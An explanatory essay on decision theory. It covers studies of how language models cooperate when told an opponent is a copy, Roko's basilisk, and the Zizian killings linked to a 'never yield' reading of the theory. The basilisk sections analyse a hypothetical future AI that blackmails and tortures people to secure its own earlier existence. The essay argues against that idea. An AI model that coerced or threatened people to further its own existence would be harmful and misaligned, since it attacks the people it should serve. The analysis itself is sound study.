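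### Copies of a program

The premise of shared reasoning is easiest to accept for computer programs, since two of them may run the same code. But even two AI agents built on the same language model may have different instructions, surrounding software or information, so they may not be running the same function on the same inputs.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. Two copies that each cooperate half the time will match only half the time, even though they run the same program. That is well below 5/7, but they are still alike enough to cooperate, because they share the same probability of cooperating, x. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each can expect 1 + 3x − x² points. This rises from 1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1, so an agent following functional decision theory who could choose x would choose to cooperate for certain.

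Researchers first tested how language models reason about such problems by asking them questions. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) separates questions with an agreed answer, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, from questions on which decision theorists disagree. The models tested had very different attitudes, but those that did better on the first kind leaned more towards EDT on the second. Those models are now old. DTBench is a later benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, and Oesterheld wrote most of them.

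Anthropic found the trend towards EDT again in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, and its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on decision theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal check in which all the leading models took one box in Newcomb's problem. It describes the check as "simply an exploration" and suggests that the models may have picked up the answer from people who write about decision theory online.

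Such answers are hard to interpret. A model that takes one box could be following either EDT or FDT, or repeating what it has read. Some attitude questions also measure something besides the model's view of decision theory. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the scoring counts in favour of CDT, but a model could think the warning is unnecessary without accepting CDT.

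### Models that play against themselves

A model may act differently in a game than it recommends in a questionnaire. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. This is consistent with their one-boxing, since nothing in a plain prisoner's dilemma indicates that the other player reasons as they do.

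In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) examined how a model plays when it is told that it is facing itself. In each of 20 rounds, a model received 10 points and decided how many to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players. With two players, each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the player who gives it, so a selfish causal agent in a single round gives nothing. An evidential agent gives if contributing a point raises her expectation of the other player's contribution by more than a quarter of a point.

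In the first two studies, each model played against a different model, but in half the games Long and Teplica falsely told it that its opponent was a copy of itself. This changed average contributions by up to four points, though not in a consistent direction. In the first study, three of the four models tended to give less to a supposed copy when told to put collective welfare first, and more when told to maximise their own points. Believing that an opponent reasons the same way should not make a player who cares about collective welfare give less.

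In the third study, four instances of one model played together with the same instructions. They were told either that the others were copies or only that they were AI agents. With four players, each point returns 0.4 to its giver, so giving a point is worthwhile only if each of the others gives more than half a point extra as a result. Claude Sonnet 4, when told to favour the group, and a selfish Qwen3 each contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when they knew they were playing copies. GPT-4o showed no significant difference, and a selfish Llama 4 gave less in the later rounds. The players were copies in both conditions, so any difference in behaviour measures the effect of being told, not the effect of likeness. Because the game was repeated, a model might also have given points early on to encourage the others to give.

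Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to their own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. Each player scored 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the other player 0. Each model was told to maximise its own points and made each decision ten times.

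With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When similarity was stated, six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Most of the nine are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

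The models' written reasoning resembles the EDT and FDT calculations. A few models treated X as the probability of a match and assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 3 − 2q, so X has to be above 75%. More often, the models assumed that a player who did not choose alike would simply defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so X has to be above only 50%. The models appealed to superrationality more often as X rose, but rarely appealed to the welfare of both players at any level of X. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not control, and so defected even at 100%. Long and Teplica point out that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produces a model's choice. Here, though, it fits the choices fairly well.

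In further tests, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models whether the score measured agreement on moral dilemmas, a personality test or Newcomb-like problems, or agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the random scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%. People can make the same mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

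The models also tended to overrate their similarity to one another. After reading another model's answers and explanations, they usually rated it between 62% and 99% similar to themselves, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that the models often answered differently. When Kundu and colleagues gave the models their measured agreement on that exam, they almost always defected against each other. When given their own similarity ratings from the same exam instead, they cooperated enough to obtain about 60% of the gain available from mutual cooperation.

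A high rating can therefore lead two models to cooperate even if neither one's choice depends on the other's reasoning. As the title of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) suggests, models that reason alike about competition may not reason alike about cooperation. For a functional agent, agreement on past questions matters only if whatever caused it will also lead both agents to the same choice in the present game.

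A single score may also be the wrong way to describe likeness. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict themselves and their surroundings with one joint model. If such an agent learns that its own actions and the other player's follow the same pattern, then considering a different action also changes its forecast of the other player. It can do this without reading the other's code or receiving a similarity rating. Two such agents cooperate in the twin dilemma. Because their reasoning is evidential, they would also take into account a match that came from a shared upbringing, which an agent following functional decision theory would ignore.

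## Does the theory give reason to fear a future AI? Roko's basilisk

If two agents can cooperate because each knows how the other reasons, perhaps one can also threaten the other without meeting her. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI could threaten people alive today in this way. His argument, now called Roko's basilisk, is probably the best-known application of timeless decision theory. Many accounts of it get both the argument and the forum's reaction wrong.

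### The post and the ban

Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because it could do so much good. It might therefore have committed to punishing people who knew that humanity was at risk of extinction but did not give all their disposable income to reducing that risk. The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes his deleted post, which called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, since they were better able to simulate the AI. Reading the post would then put a person in danger, as a glance from the legendary basilisk does.

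Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. When another member said that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. Bensinger pointed to this exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) because many writers had assumed that the argument was meant to raise money.

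Yudkowsky replied to the post angrily and partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He also thought it was obviously right to accept every mutually beneficial trade with such agents and ignore all their blackmail. Then he deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject from the forum.

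Many people concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument, and his comment gave them some reason to, since it said that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". In a later account on Reddit, he admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version might be right. He said he deleted the post because he "was afraid some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard, and because reading about such ideas could do nobody any good. The comment and the later account are compatible, since even in 2010 he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger.

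The ban drew attention to the idea. LessWrong members could not discuss it on their own forum, so for several years most people learned about it from RationalWiki, a website critical of the community. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one reader called the attempt to hush up the idea a mistake and wrote that the post should have been a "teaching moment". The ban was over by October 2015. The basilisk reached a wider public when a joke about it brought together Elon Musk and the singer Grimes, as The Conversation recounted in *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. It was still in circulation in 2026, when Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* opened with it and described it as popular among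 "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists".

There is little first-hand evidence of how much distress the basilisk has caused. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had had "terrible nightmares" about it. The claim that readers had nervous breakdowns seems to come from a newspaper's report of a rumour. Gwern, a longtime LessWrong member, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. But at least one person came to fear it because of decision theory. Horosphere, a more recent member, first dismissed the argument on causal grounds, then learned about FDT, "at which point it made sense". Because of the basilisk, Horosphere would not now work on making AI safe, even if able to contribute.

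### The argument in four steps

Without its benevolent AI, Roko's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A future AI will want to have existed sooner, or to have been more likely to exist.
2. It will be able to model people who foresaw it, and they can model it.
3. It will punish those who foresaw it and did not help, because a policy of doing so gives people a reason to help.
4. People who reason as it expects will therefore help now.

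The wiki gives a simpler example. Alice lives before Bob exists, but she has read his source code. She sees that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she does not. If she is certain that Bob will exist one day, she has a reason to leave the money, even though he has not yet done anything.

The first step is plausible for an AI with almost any goal, since it can pursue the goal only if it exists. It is less clear that a benevolent AI would take the third. Yudkowsky pointed out that torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values, so an AI that used them would not be pursuing what humanity wants. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, Horosphere's defence of the argument, therefore replaces the benevolent AI with one that wants to maximise something that depends on its own existence.

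The third and fourth steps depend on each other. The AI has a reason to punish only if people would respond to the threat, and people have a reason to respond only if the AI would punish. It is consistent to suppose that the AI punishes and people help, but equally consistent to suppose that people ignore the AI and it punishes nobody. Someone who uses the argument to frighten people has to explain why anyone should expect the first outcome rather than the second.

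### What a causal AI would do

By the time the AI can punish anyone, it already exists, so punishing people would use resources without changing when it was built. An AI that follows CDT therefore has no reason to carry out the threat, and anyone able to read its code would know that. It might punish some people to frighten others into obeying it, but that would be ordinary deterrence, aimed at people who can see what it does.

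This protection comes from the AI's decision theory, not the human's. A person who follows CDT and is certain that the AI will punish her if she doesn't help has a good reason to help, because not helping would cause the punishment.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a related weakness in a case called retro blackmail. A researcher obtains an AI's original source code and will use it to predict whether the AI would pay. The AI can then rewrite itself so that it never pays. If it follows CDT, it sees no point in doing so, because the researcher will look at the old code, which the change does not affect. It overlooks that a simulation of the old code will consider the same change and reach the same conclusion.

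Some LessWrong members doubt that a powerful AI would stay with CDT. One of them, Tailcalled, answered that an AI might find it useful to turn itself into an agent that honours non-causal deals, but only deals that begin after the change. This is the "Son-of-CDT" that Yudkowsky described, and it would have no reason to threaten people who lived before it. Horosphere replied that a policy of punishing could still increase the share of possible worlds in which such an AI exists. But an AI that starts from CDT does not evaluate its options that way, so the reply works only for an AI that used something like FDT from the beginning.

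### What a functional AI would do

An AI that follows FDT asks what would have happened if its decision function had returned a different policy. Suppose that one person's help is worth G to it and that punishing her would cost it k. Let h be the probability that she helps if its policy is to punish people who don't, and n the probability that she helps if its policy is to punish nobody. The value of the threat to the AI is then:

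(h − n) × G − (1 − h) × k

If the person ignores such threats, h equals n and the first term disappears. That leaves only what the AI would lose by punishing her, so an AI that models her correctly leaves her alone. Yudkowsky called this policy of ignoring threats obvious in 2010, and it works the same way as the functional agent's refusal to pay a blackmailer. One reader quoted in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought the simplest answer was that people should ignore non-causal blackmail for the same reason they ignore ordinary blackmail.

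The protection is weaker if the AI cannot tell people apart. Suppose nobody would help without the threat, and the AI gains 1,000 times as much from one person's help as it loses by punishing one person. Threatening everyone is then worthwhile if more than about one person in a thousand would give in, so someone who refuses could suffer because of what others do. But an AI that has to treat everyone alike can hardly model individuals in the way the second step requires.

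Refusing therefore makes punishment less likely, but does not make it impossible. Let c be the cost to a person of helping and d the harm of the punishment. Let u be the probability that some AI punishes her if she ignores the threat, and v the probability that some AI punishes her if she helps. Under FDT, she should ignore the threat when:

(u − v) × d < c

An AI that predicts her accurately adds nothing to u. The rest of u is the chance that an AI misjudges her, cannot distinguish her from others, or hurts people for some other reason. If helping costs her $10,000 and she considers the punishment as bad as losing $10 billion, she should ignore the threat only if the difference between u and v is less than one in a million. FDT removes the main reason to think u is large, but it does not determine how large the remainder is, which depends on facts about future AI systems.

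### Is an evidential reasoner more exposed?

An evidential agent also has a reason to ignore the basilisk. If she has only imagined the threat, she can treat her own refusal as evidence that people who reason like her refuse, and hence that an AI would gain little by threatening them. XOR blackmail is different because she has already received a letter when she decides, and she pays even though paying accomplishes nothing.

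An evidential reasoner is more vulnerable to the threat if she is convinced that a particular AI has already decided to punish people who do not help. Refusing is then no longer evidence that the threat is empty, so she gives in, as she does to the mechanical blackmailer. A causal reasoner with the same conviction also gives in. An AI that foresaw this would have a motive to threaten either of them that it would not have for threatening a functional agent.

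An AI that follows evidential decision theory is less dangerous than one that follows functional decision theory. Once it can punish people, it presumably knows who helped, so punishing the others would give it no further evidence about the past. It would have a reason to punish them only if it judged its policies by the beliefs it held before it learned who helped. Even then, Horosphere suggests, it might go through this reasoning in a closed-off part of its mind, to get whatever evidence that provides about how humans reasoned in the past, and then decline to torture anyone.

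### Can a person model the AI well enough?

In retro blackmail, the blackmailer has a complete copy of his victim's code, and Alice has a complete copy of Bob's code, but nobody has the code of a superintelligent AI that does not exist.

Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that the AI would most like people to believe the threat and help, and then to avoid using resources to punish the rest. This would be defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A person would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons to be confident that it would carry out its threat instead. Yudkowsky thought that nobody, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to the blackmail even if they tried.

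The point applies even to someone who is frightened into helping. Her fear comes from a forum post or a magazine article, and she would have been just as frightened if the AI's policy were to punish nobody. So h equals n for her as well, and a functional AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. The threat would be worth carrying out only if her expectations depended on what the AI will really do.

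Horosphere answers that she needs to understand only the part of the AI's reasoning that bears on the threat, which is small and simple enough for a human to follow. She does not need to model everything, but she does need to know that this reasoning determines what the AI does and that nothing else the AI knows would overrule it. Understanding an argument for punishing people is not evidence that a particular AI will act on it.

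### Other imagined AIs

A LessWrong member called Interstice argued that no human could make an informed decision to obey one such AI, because so many possible AIs might want to influence their creators, and especially because the others would have an incentive to punish anyone who obeyed it. These rivals increase v in the inequality above. If they make v as large as u, helping does not reduce the danger.

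Horosphere thinks that AIs able to threaten people without causal contact could also coordinate with each other. If so, they might agree to prohibit such threats. Horosphere takes this possibility seriously and fears only that the agreement would exclude humans, as human agreements exclude farm animals.

Friendly AIs could also make threats unprofitable. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI would probably act to cancel the effect of any real blackmail, removing the motive for it. Horosphere considers a hostile AI that expects to lose a millionth of the space it could otherwise reach because friendly AIs object to its torturing people. To be worthwhile, punishing people would then have to increase the share of worlds in which the hostile AI exists by at least as much. Horosphere finds such an increase plausible but does not estimate its size.

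A person whose help mattered would also have some bargaining power. One reader of Bensinger's post joked that anyone who accepted the basilisk's terms had got a bad deal, and should threaten to build a rival AI unless the basilisk went far out of its way to please them.

### The link to Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain an infinite reward if they were right. RationalWiki called the basilisk a futurist version of Pascal’s wager. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler discusses the basilisk as implicit religion, in which people’s commitments take a religious form.

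A closer comparison is Pascal's mugging, which replaces the infinite reward with a finite but enormous threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the problem to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In its example, a stranger tells an AI that values only paperclips that he controls an infinite universe. He threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives him a tiny amount of resources. The AI thinks he is almost certainly lying, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth is enough to make it hand over the resources.

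The mugger can overcome any remaining doubt by threatening something worse, which takes him no effort. The same is true of the basilisk, because however small the difference between u and v, someone can describe a torture so terrible that d makes up for it. A person who reasons this way has to obey whoever tells the most frightening story, though she has no more reason to believe most such stories than their opposites.

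Horosphere objects that the comparison ends there, because people would build the basilisk on this planet, perhaps within a few decades, so it would not be an arbitrary being in another universe. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligent AI as too remote to consider, but a high probability of superintelligence does not imply a high probability that it will punish people for failing to build it, or that it will spare those who helped. A reader of *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* made a similar point, that extreme suffering outweighs everything else only if it is also likely enough.

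### The best case for taking it seriously

Horosphere's strongest point is that LessWrong members agree the basilisk does not work but disagree on why. None of their objections is a proof. The AI might also give up little to carry out its threat by torturing people only in a small, randomly chosen share of the worlds in which it exists. And the idea still disturbs many people after they read the objections, so some may act on it. Horosphere concludes that a rational person who has already thought about the basilisk in depth would help speed up AI progress, since she can no longer protect herself by refusing to think about it.

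The objections to Roko's basilisk are compatible, and each gives a further reason to doubt the threat, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to. If the AI punished people in only one world out of a million, it would need a millionth of the resources, but anyone who refused to help would also be a million times less likely to be punished. People's distress would give the AI a motive to punish only if the distress led them to help and depended on what the AI will actually do.

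The advice to help is weaker still. If the AI is hostile, the harm from helping it goes far beyond the money donated, because helping increases the danger to everyone, including the person who helps. She would also be trusting an AI that tortures people to spare her in return. And she can still refuse, since a functional agent does not need to have committed herself in advance.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong guide for anxious readers, states that acausal extortion, meaning extortion that works without causal influence, "really just doesn't work on humans". It adds that if some version did work, thinking about it would presumably do harm. This is sensible advice for a reader who wants to know what to do, but it is less satisfying as an argument, because someone who is already worried wants to know whether the first claim is true.

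The general theory of such threats remains open. No one has formally shown that agents who follow TDT or UDT would give in to blackmail, or defined a state of affairs in which no blackmail occurs. One difficulty is distinguishing threats from trades. A reader of the wiki page asked about an AI that helps those who tried to create it and does nothing to anyone else. Such an AI could give people the same incentive as the basilisk, but Yudkowsky's policy is to ignore the basilisk's threat and accept the other AI's offer if both sides gain. To apply this policy, an agent needs to know how the AI would have treated her if it had not been trying to influence her.

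A reader of Horosphere's post suggested writing a program whose reasoning leads it to give in to such a threat, and checking whether each step is valid. Horosphere had not tried to work through the argument for particular possible worlds, partly because analyzing any single world would not settle the question and partly for fear of becoming "more deeply entangled".

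## Does the theory say never to give in? The Zizians and refusal at any cost

Unlike ignoring an imagined AI, refusing to yield to a landlord or a police officer may harm the person who refuses within minutes. Critics of a small group called the Zizians say its members read timeless decision theory as a reason never to give in to anyone. Authorities have linked people in the group to six violent deaths since 2022.

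### The deaths and the charges

Outsiders named the group after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved in rationalist circles in the San Francisco Bay Area. Authorities describe LaSota as the leader, but according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), her lawyers say she rejects the term and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes the members as clever young computer scientists with seemingly radical views on gender, AI, veganism and the treatment of animals. In early 2026, seven of them were in jail in three states, awaiting trial.

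Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, was the first to die, in 2022, during an attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California. Lind survived. Prosecutors charged two others, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) reports that Leatham is accused of impaling Lind with a sword. The Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims* explains that California's felony murder rule allows the murder charge when someone dies during a serious crime, whether or not the defendants meant to kill.

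Lind was due to be the main witness at their trial, but someone stabbed him to death in January 2025. Prosecutors charged another member, Maximilian Snyder, with the killing. In April 2025 a judge halted the case against Dao over doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). The case was still on hold in early 2026, when Dao's lawyer said Dao was not guilty.

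Richard and Rita Zajko died in a shooting at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder, burglary and conspiracy, and said she had not acted alone. She denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

Border Patrol agent David Maland died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont on 20 January 2025, a few days after Lind died. Prosecutors say Teresa Youngblut opened fire on him. Another agent wounded her and killed her companion, Felix Bauckholt. She has pleaded not guilty to murder, and the U.S. Department of Justice is seeking the death penalty. Her lawyers see reasons to question the accuracy of the official account (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). On 28 September 2026, her case had its first hearing in more than a year. The judge,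 worried about the slow exchange of evidence, promised regular hearings and set the next for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025, after a landowner complained about people in box trucks on his property. All three face state charges of trespassing and of possessing guns and drugs illegally. LaSota also faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. None of these charges is for killing anyone. The Associated Press reported that the judge in the federal case ordered an evaluation of LaSota's mental competence. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would represent herself.

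### What LaSota wrote about decision theory

Much of the vocabulary on LaSota's blog, *Sinceriously*, came from MIRI's work. In the post *Choices Made Long Ago*, she argued that any choice is a trade between amounts of things a person might value, and that it is therefore a good approximation to treat all of a person's choices as made once, outside time, and there to be discovered.

Timeless decision theory doesn't imply that one should never give in, because a decision function can return different acts for different inputs. LaSota's description leaves out most of the inputs, so a quarrel over $100 and a confrontation with armed police can look like the same choice between giving in and standing firm.

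Critics attribute to the group an argument that applies this picture to conflict. If a person has made one choice for all confrontations, giving in once means that she gives in whenever someone pushes hard enough, and anyone who can tell this has a reason to push. If she would keep fighting no matter how much it harmed her, nobody who understood this would start a fight with her. So she should never yield, even when fighting will harm her far more than meeting the other side's demand would.

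LaSota also wrote against stretching the theory. In *Lies About Honesty*, she criticised people who said that decision theory obliged them to vote. Before the 2016 election, she estimated how far other people's choices depended on the same reasoning as hers and decided that voting was not worth her time. She argued that if such links were common, a large group could all stop paying taxes and the government would be unable to punish them. This good argument also applies to resisting the police. One person's decision to fight an arrest does not make thousands of others fight theirs, so it does not make arrests impractical.

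She treated resistance to threats as partly psychological. She described a period when she feared that hostile AIs would torture her for trying to save the world, a fear much like the one Roko's basilisk inspires. She wrote that her deliberate reasoning might follow a good decision theory, but that her intuitive mind did not, and that this left her vulnerable.

### Threats that refusal can prevent

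Under the threshold rule for blackmail, a functional agent refuses only if b × d is less than a × c. Here a is the chance that someone who yields faces the threat, b is the chance that someone who refuses faces it, c is the cost of yielding, and d is the harm from refusing. Suppose that yielding in a dispute costs a tenant $10,000, and that a violent confrontation would be as bad for her as losing $5 million. Refusing is then better only if b is less than a/500, so her readiness to fight would have to prevent more than 499 of every 500 such disputes.

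A blackmailer might be selective enough for that, but landlords, courts and police officers mostly are not. A landlord goes to court because the rent is overdue, and an officer who stops a car usually knows little about how the driver makes decisions. In these cases a and b are about equal, so refusing makes sense only if fighting would do less harm than complying. When police expect resistance, they will probably send more officers, which makes d larger without making b smaller.

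Ordinary enforcement also differs from blackmail in what the other side gains by following through. A blackmailer who publishes the secret ruins himself and gains nothing, while a landlord who evicts a tenant gets his property back, whether or not she ever meant to cooperate. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person making the threat would still carry it out if he were certain that it would not change the target's behaviour and that nobody else would hear of it. The landlord would still evict, but a corrupt official who looks for people likely to pay bribes would not follow through, so he counts as a blackmailer.

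A court that jails one person partly to deter others fails this test, since it might not jail her if nobody else would hear of it. But the court isn't responding to a prediction that she will defy it either, and defying it won't keep her out of jail. The test identifies people who act for their own sake, while the threshold rule also covers those who act to impress a wider audience.

Someone who follows a single rule in every conflict has to accept its consequences in the worst one. Suppose a woman could meet 1,000 petty bullies over her life, each of whom would take $100 from her if she would pay and would leave her alone if she wouldn't. She will also face one arrest, whatever her policy is. Complying would cost her $1,000, and fighting the arrest would cost her the equivalent of $10 million.

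| Policy | Cost from bullies | Cost of the arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | $100,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Never yield | $0 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Refuse the bullies, comply with the arrest | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The last policy is by far the best, and functional decision theory recommends it. In Dai's updateless theory, "refuse bullies and comply with police" also counts as a single policy. Neither theory requires the agent to do the same thing in every dispute.

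A defender of blanket refusal could reply that the threshold rule rewards a blackmailer for making his threat worse, because one who sometimes misjudges people will get his money if he threatens enough harm. An agent who refuses no matter how terrible the threat removes that reward.

This is a weakness of conditional refusal. But the loss from blanket refusal, b × d, also grows with the threat, without limit. The reply also applies only to people who choose their threats with her response in mind, so it gives her no reason to fight an officer who would have stopped her car anyway.

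### When both sides refuse

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses face. The table gives the payoffs in money instead of pride and injury.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | $0 each | Agent −$1,000, other $1,000 |
| **Agent holds firm** | Agent $1,000, other −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 each |

Let p be the probability that the other driver holds firm whatever the agent does. Her expected payoffs are:

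- Yield: −p × $1,000
- Hold firm: (1 − p) × $1,000 − p × $1,000,000

Holding firm is better only if p is below 0.1%. So if people cannot recognise one another's policies, "never yield" does better only while fewer than one person in 1,000 follows it, which makes it an odd principle to adopt on behalf of everyone who reasons alike.

Under functional decision theory, the same point is even clearer when the other driver is the agent's twin. If their shared function returns "hold firm", both crash and lose $1,000,000, and if it returns "yield", neither loses anything. So the agent should yield. An agent who always held firm would do well against timid opponents but would crash when facing her own copy, the one opponent whose choice her reasoning is certain to determine.

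If one driver commits to going straight by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, and the other sees this in time, he has to swerve to avoid a crash. Each driver therefore wants to commit first. If both throw their wheels out at the same moment, they crash, although neither wanted to.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described a more general form of this trap in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents who can predict one another don't need to see a steering wheel thrown out of the window, because each can work out what the other has committed to. An agent who predicts that her opponent will hold firm has a reason to give way, so she may gain by committing before she considers what he will do. But that is when she knows least, and two agents who both commit this early may bind themselves to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo was mainly worried about AI systems that could modify themselves, but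 anyone who can make a credible resolution has the same incentive.

Someone who resolves never to yield commits herself in every such contest before learning who her opponent is. In a confrontation with the police, she also commits too late, because they have already committed. A police force deals with thousands of people, and if it let go of everyone who fought, many more would fight. The force should therefore refuse to back down for the same reason that a functional agent should refuse blackmail. She ought to predict this, and therefore to know that her own refusal will lead to the outcome in the bottom right corner of the table.

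Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler way to avoid exploitation in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10, the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, the proposer can expect slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by being greedy. The two still reach a deal about five times in six, so when they honestly disagree about what is fair, they lose much less than they would under a rule of always refusing. The method does not work for a gunfight, though, because it needs a risk that can be divided.

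### How much the theory explains

Rationalists who defend the theory call the inference a misapplication, and they are right about the mathematics. The inference ignores all four quantities on which the rule depends. It also assumes that strangers can read a person's policy, when even Dai doubts that people can work out how their own decisions relate to anyone else's. But an invalid argument can still influence people, so the theory may still have played a part in what happened.

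The theory may also be easy to misuse in this way. An agent who follows it accepts a loss she could avoid, for the sake of a policy, and treats the threat in front of her as a rare mistake by someone who should have known better. If she has misjudged how well refusal deters people, this removes the obvious way to correct her error. Suppose she believes that a blackmailer almost never writes to refusers. She will expect to lose little by refusing, even if he writes to everyone. Receiving letter after letter should make her suspect that her estimate was wrong, but she could miss this if she is proud of never updating on a threat.

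A careful functional agent can guard against this by adopting a policy of no longer refusing if the threats keep coming, and by starting with a more cautious estimate. A CDT agent doesn't need this safeguard, because she considers only what refusing will cause from now on. The complaint that the theory's advice does the most harm to people who overestimate how well others can predict them doesn't depend on any view about Newcomb's problem.

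Other critics point to how the group lived. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, examined several of its troubled offshoots and put much of the blame on isolation from outsiders and long, intense scrutiny of one another's minds. Open Vallejo looks to personal history, tracing the unravelling of Leatham's life to her arrest at a protest against a nonprofit at a Californian campground, before any of the deaths.

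Many people have encountered the theory without harming anyone, which supports this view. Thousands have read LessWrong's posts on blackmail, while the violence that authorities describe involves a handful of people who knew one another. The doctrine alone is therefore not enough to cause violence. But the comparison doesn't rule out that isolation and the theory acted together. Isolation could have made an extreme reading of the theory seem reasonable, and that reading could then have made conflicts harder to end.

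Some of the allegations fit the doctrine better than others. If the prosecutors are right, the attack on a landlord and the shootout at a traffic stop look like refusals to yield, though they also look like anger or panic. The Pennsylvania case fits badly, because nobody has described a threat that the killers could have been resisting. A few hours before Rita Zajko died, according to the prosecutor, she texted her daughter to say she was sorry for the rift between them.

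LaSota herself has reportedly been willing to give in at times. Authorities allege that she faked her death to escape charges over a 2019 protest, which would be evasion rather than defiance. The trooper who arrested her in Maryland testified that she had told him the three were willing to leave, though they would not identify themselves. Since then, she and others have hired lawyers, filed motions and asked courts to dismiss their cases. In court filings, Zajko blames informers, police and prosecutors. WHYY's overview of the seven defendants does not mention decision theory.

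The evidence for a direct link is thus mostly a resemblance between an argument and some of the alleged acts. Trials could add messages or testimony about what the defendants were thinking. For now, isolation and personal conflict are better supported explanations. The theory most likely played a smaller part, by helping people already in a fight tell themselves that backing down would be irrational.
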